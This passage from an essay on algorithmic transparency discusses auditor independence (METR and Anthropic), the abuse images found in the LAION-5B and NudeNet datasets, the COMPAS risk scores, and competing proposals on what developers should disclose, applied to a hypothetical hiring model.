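There is good evidence from outside AI on how to make auditors more truthful. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted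 less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much was due to the payment alone, and a pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgment about misalignment. But a government could copy most of the design by charging AI companies a levy and assigning the auditors itself.

An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company it evaluates. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of its models, but it could not have done the work without the company's consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because it has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have such ties, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts employees of AI companies.

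The charge about social ties looks weaker given what METR has published. In May, METR (2026) wrote that a section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and the October review was also unflattering. The other two charges are harder to answer. The November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, although a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

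### What the public has to take on trust

A borrower who distrusts the bank gains little from a confidential audit unless she trusts the auditor, whom she did not choose. METR admitted that the November redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

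Some people want public disclosure because regulators may fail to act. Talbert replies that disclosure would only move enforcement to people who are not accountable for the results, and proposes stronger auditors instead. This argument underrates uninvited outsiders. Hong and colleagues found passports in CommonPool, and a forum post exposed faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, because anyone could look. An auditor might have found the same things, but only if somebody had hired one and asked the right question.

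A company can reduce how much others have to trust it without revealing anything right away. Anthropic could publish a cryptographic commitment to each passage it withholds, much as the bank does for its weights. If the passages became public later, in court or by Anthropic's choice, anyone could confirm that they were the ones METR had read.

The developer could also publish the passages itself once they were too old to help a competitor, but this may be too late to do much good. Brinsa points out that when a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen between an advance inside the company and its disclosure. Delay suits the bank better, because it could publish each scoring rule on the day it stopped using it, so that people could check their old refusals. But if the new rule were much the same, applicants could use the old one to game it.

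## How the costs are weighed against the benefits of openness

Outsiders have found worse things in public training data than the passports in CommonPool. In 2023 they found pictures of child abuse in LAION-5B, a similar collection. Its publication allowed them to find the pictures, but had also helped to spread them.

### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

Like CommonPool, LAION-5B is a list of web addresses of pictures, with their captions. LAION, a German nonprofit, built the list, which has about 5.8 billion addresses. Stable Diffusion, one of the most popular image generators, was trained on parts of it.

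In August 2022, someone told Hugging Face, a website where people could download the LAION-5B list, about a caption that seemed to concern paedophilia. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, one of LAION-5B's engineers replied the following March that the link was dead. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, found another suspicious caption and alerted David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the misuse of technology.

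Searching for such pictures is illegal, so Thiel did not download any. He sent web addresses from the list to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. At the usual limit of five requests a second, checking the whole list would have taken 37 years, so he used other details in the list to choose which entries to check. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such material, verified matches.

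*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported the results that December. Thiel had found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30% of the links he checked were already dead, so people who had downloaded the pictures earlier may have received more abuse images.

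Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that he could do this analysis only because the developers had been open about their training data. He suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. If a company had kept a similar collection private, Champandard would have had no captions to read, and the company might never have checked it.

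Other people could search the list too. In May 2024, Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of them but removed the links anyway (LAION, 2024).

### What publication had already spread

LAION withdrew the list on December 19, 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out. But anyone who had already downloaded all the pictures had illegal ones, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid them. Some victims appeared in the collection repeatedly, and each download gave another person or company pictures of their abuse. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that when no central authority hosts an open dataset, it is hard to clean the data or stop people from sharing it.

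Even a corrected list could do harm, because people could compare it with the old one to find the removed links. LAION's new version, published in August 2024, left out 2,236 links that matched records from Thiel and two child-protection organisations. To hide these, LAION removed about 65 million entries in all, so only about one in 29,000 deleted links had matched. Although the project is devoted to openness, it now requires researchers to state their affiliation to get access, which is a form of partial disclosure.

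LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit, since many of those links are probably dead. That limit applies only to pictures the organisations already knew about. Thiel guessed that the total might be two to five times what he had found.

Thiel thought most of the harm came from the released models rather than the list. People had probably built thousands of models from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and in at least five cases within a few months they apparently used such models to make sexual pictures of real schoolchildren. The illegal training pictures may not have contributed much to this, because a model trained on legal pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two. The company Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face eight months after Thiel's report, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers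 say*.

LAION could have kept the benefits of openness and avoided some of this damage. According to Thiel, it could have filtered out every known abuse image by working with a child-protection organisation while building the list. LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from the press one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have let LAION withdraw the links sooner.

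### A dataset nobody checked and a model nobody could see

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found a similar problem in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to build software for detecting nudity. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 pictures that the Centre knew or suspected showed the abuse of minors. A website had offered the collection for download since June 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or used a model trained on it. Publishing the collection made the discovery possible, but six years passed before anyone with the right tools examined it.

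An earlier investigation needed much less disclosure. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used public records to study COMPAS, the program that produced Eric Loomis's secret risk score. It obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. Among those who were not charged, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of white defendants. The journalists found this disparity from scores and outcomes alone, though they could not tell which weights had caused it.

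### De Laat's retreat from total transparency

These cases show that openness can be very valuable, but not how much of it to require. De Laat starts from full disclosure to everyone and finds no reason to limit it for websites that rank hotels and restaurants. A hotel owner who learns that cleanliness counts will clean the rooms. The rankings are simple weighted sums, and the sites gain trust by explaining them. A bank's model is different because its features only help to predict whether a borrower will repay.

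For such predictive models, he gradually accepts limits on transparency. To protect privacy, only oversight bodies should see the datasets, although each person may inspect her own entry. To prevent gaming, the public should not see the model either, but people affected by a decision should get an explanation of it. He also takes from Zarsky the warning that if a published security model counts religion or nationality against travellers, other people may become more suspicious of everyone who shares that religion or nationality. This is a real danger, but hiding the model would also keep the members of that group from learning that officials were treating them as suspects.

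De Laat yields to companies' concerns about competition for a different reason. He thinks companies can prosper while sharing their work, as some open-source software firms do, but recognizes that most refuse to. So he settles for confidential inspection, first of algorithms used for public purposes and perhaps later of private ones. This is a judgment about what companies will accept and does not show that disclosure would harm society. He also wants developers to prefer models that people can understand, even if they are somewhat less accurate, because even an inspector would learn little from a model that people can't understand.

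He presents his conclusion as provisional. If models became understandable and hard to game, and companies gave up their claims to secrecy, he would open the models to the public. Until then, nearly everything depends on the oversight bodies, and he says little about whether they would do their job well. If LAION-5B's captions had been open only to such a body, far fewer people would have received the illegal pictures, but Champandard could not have raised the alarm.

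### Disclosures that cost very little

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested in September 2024, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that many disclosures involve no serious conflict with privacy or competition. They claim that the industry is not yet "at the Pareto frontier", meaning that companies could disclose more without giving up anything else of value.

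Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose how they obtain data, manage risks, protect weights and test models before release, and how people then use the models. Very little of this is personal information. Companies already produce much of it for their own use, and publishing what competitors already know does them little harm. They can give more sensitive commercial information to the government, if it can keep that information secure.

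A developer could, for example, state whether it had checked its training pictures against child-protection organisations' lists. The answer would reveal no pictures and would hardly help a competitor, but in the case of LAION-5B, a "no" would have given people a reason to investigate years earlier. A developer might also answer falsely, so the report's recommendation of legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers is important.

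The argument is less useful for deciding whether to release weights and raw data, where the conflicts are real. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing a company's internal training data could threaten privacy. They "strongly believe" that the industry can disclose more at minimal cost, but do not measure that cost. Even a disclosure that takes little work can hurt a particular company. A company that had never checked its pictures, for example, might lose customers by admitting it. That loss doesn't justify secrecy, because customers ought to know that the pictures weren't checked.

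### Errors as a reason for suspicion

A company with a poor model has at least as much reason to claim trade secrecy as one with a good model. Cofone and Strandburg therefore examine the motives of those who ask for secrecy. They regard public agencies, and private firms with legal duties such as not discriminating, as agents who make decisions on the public's behalf. These agents know far more than the public about how well they perform, which lets them save money or effort in ways that harm the public.

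The test uses a model's error profile, which separately counts the deserving people the model rejects and the undeserving people it accepts in each social group.

| Error profile | What might explain it | What follows for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors of either kind in any group | Careful work | Trade secrecy is most plausible; gaming is usually difficult |
| Many errors of both kinds | Poor work, unless accuracy would cost too much | Neither excuse is plausible, so wide disclosure |
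| A moderate number, mostly of one kind | A sensible choice, or avoiding only the errors that hurt the decision-maker | The decision-maker must justify the imbalance |
| A moderate number, distributed differently between groups | Lack of data, neglect or bias | Presumption of further disclosure, with details people could game perhaps going only to an oversight body |

Amazon's experience shows why the last pattern matters in hiring. The company trained a CV-screening model on its past hiring data, which reflected years of preference for men, and the model disadvantaged women. Amazon found this in its own tests and abandoned the model, but the public learned of it only when Reuters reported it in 2018.

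Suppose a vendor sells employers a model for screening job applications. Experts read 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women in full, and decide that 500 in each group deserve an interview. They then compare their decisions with the model's.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving applicants rejected | 50 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Undeserving applicants accepted | 150 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
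| All errors | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |

The model is wrong about 20% of men and 20% of women, but it rejects deserving women three times as often as deserving men. An employer with plenty of good applicants may not notice, because it pays for interviews with weak candidates but loses little by missing a few strong ones. Cofone and Strandburg would require the vendor to explain the pattern.

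Unequal error rates can have an innocent explanation. Suppose a score sorts defendants into high and low risk, and in each of two groups, 60% of high-risk people and 20% of low-risk people reoffend. The score rates 500 of 1,000 people in the first group as high risk, and 250 of 1,000 in the second. It then wrongly rates as high risk 200 of the 600 people who don't reoffend in the first group, or 33%, but only 100 of 700 in the second, or 14%. The developer of COMPAS made a similar defence, arguing that a given score meant the same risk for black and white defendants. The hiring vendor cannot use this defence, because the experts found equal numbers of deserving men and women.

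An imbalance between false alarms and missed cases can also be misleading. Cofone and Strandburg cite a finding that over 99% of the predictions made by PredPol, a program that forecasts crime for the police, were false alarms. They blame the customers' incentives, since police departments complain about missed crimes but not about false alarms. They may be right, but crime at any particular place and time is rare, so even useful predictions of it would usually be false alarms.

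These examples are good reasons to let decision-makers rebut the presumption, as Cofone and Strandburg do. Their claim that equal error profiles show a model is unbiased is weaker. If the experts who read the applications shared past managers' prejudices, they would count some deserving women as correctly rejected, and the table would understate the model's bias.

### Where the approaches differ

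If the vendor claims that applicants would game a published list of features, someone has to prove or disprove it. De Laat starts from total transparency, which formally puts the burden of proof on the vendor, but in practice he treats a plausible risk of gaming as enough reason not to publish the list. Cofone and Strandburg would ask the vendor why applicants are more likely to game the model than to correct its mistakes. This seems fairer, because the vendor, unlike a rejected applicant, knows which features applicants can fake. Bommasani and colleagues offer no rule for disputes about a single model, since they advise lawmakers on what a whole industry should disclose.

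They also differ over how far to trust oversight bodies. De Laat relies on them most. Cofone and Strandburg assume for their analysis that such bodies will hold decision-makers to account, though they recognise that ensuring this is hard. Bommasani and colleagues often prefer disclosure to the public, because governments have limited resources and citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm. Some commenters on their draft doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI.

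The search of LAION-5B partly supports both views. An outsider noticed the captions, but Thiel needed a restricted service to check the pictures and an official partner to confirm what they were. A good system would let outsiders raise suspicions and require someone with greater access to investigate.

Finally, the three sources treat companies' losses differently. Cofone and Strandburg judge a loss by whether the vendor could still recover its investment, not by how many sales it would lose to copies. Bommasani and colleagues try to protect competitive advantage without drawing this distinction, while de Laat treats the companies' claims mainly as a political obstacle. Cofone and Strandburg are right to separate private losses from social ones, but their approach requires evidence about investment that regulators will seldom have for a particular product.

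### What the hiring vendor should disclose

Suppose the hiring model uses degrees, years of experience and career breaks, and takes off 12 points for a break longer than six months. The table gives the main benefit and drawback of disclosing each item to each audience.

| Item | Applicants | Rivals | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Gain: women learn how often the model wrongly rejects them. Cost: almost none | Gain: a standard to beat. Cost: the vendor may lose sales to better models | Gain: a reason to investigate. Cost: time spent checking the figures | Gain: anyone can compare vendors. Cost: a badly chosen sample may mislead people |
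| Feature list | Gain: they learn that breaks count. Cost: some may hide them | Gain: a few ideas. Cost: the vendor's lead shrinks slightly | Gain: it can spot features that disadvantage women. Cost: very little | Gain: people can object to a feature. Cost: some may think worse of people with career breaks |
| Weights | Gain: they can work out and challenge their scores. Cost: some will tailor their CVs to the model | Gain: a free copy. Cost: the vendor may invest less | Gain: it can test invented applications. Cost: a possible leak | Gain: independent experts can test the model. Cost: gaming may lead to worse hiring |
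| Past applications | Gain: they can check their own records. Cost: strangers can read them too | Gain: free training data. Cost: the vendor may collect less | Gain: it can trace the bias to past decisions. Cost: a possible leak | Gain: researchers can study hiring. Cost: past applicants permanently lose their privacy |

All three approaches support publishing the error rates. Cofone and Strandburg would make this compulsory. Bommasani and colleagues want developers of general-purpose models to publish test results, and their reasoning also applies to hiring software. De Laat does not discuss error rates separately, but his objections hardly apply to them.

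They also agree, for different reasons, that the vendor should not publish the past applications. A regulator could read them in confidence, and de Laat would give oversight bodies the power to demand datasets from private companies as well as public ones. Each applicant should be able to check her own record.

None of the three would start by publishing the weights. Cofone and Strandburg would have a regulator examine them because of the gap between men and women, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that sensitive commercial information can go to the government. De Laat wants the same kind of inspection but expects private companies to accept it only later. Cofone and Strandburg might also let competitors see enough to build a fairer model, and reward the vendor in some other way if it needed that to recover its investment.

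They disagree more about the feature list. De Laat would keep it from the public as long as applicants could manipulate the features. Cofone and Strandburg would publish the features that are hard to fake, such as degrees that an employer can verify, and might show the rest only to the regulator. Bommasani and colleagues' reasoning supports publishing whatever rivals already know, which probably includes the use of degrees and experience.

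Career breaks are the difficult case, because an applicant can hide one by giving only years on her CV. This corrects the model's mistake if she deserves the interview, but deceives the employer if she doesn't. A regulator with the weights and past applications could check whether people who had taken breaks did worse at work, or whether past managers had simply rejected them. If the 12-point penalty for breaks reflects only the managers' preference, the vendor should remove it, and applicants would then have no reason to hide their breaks.
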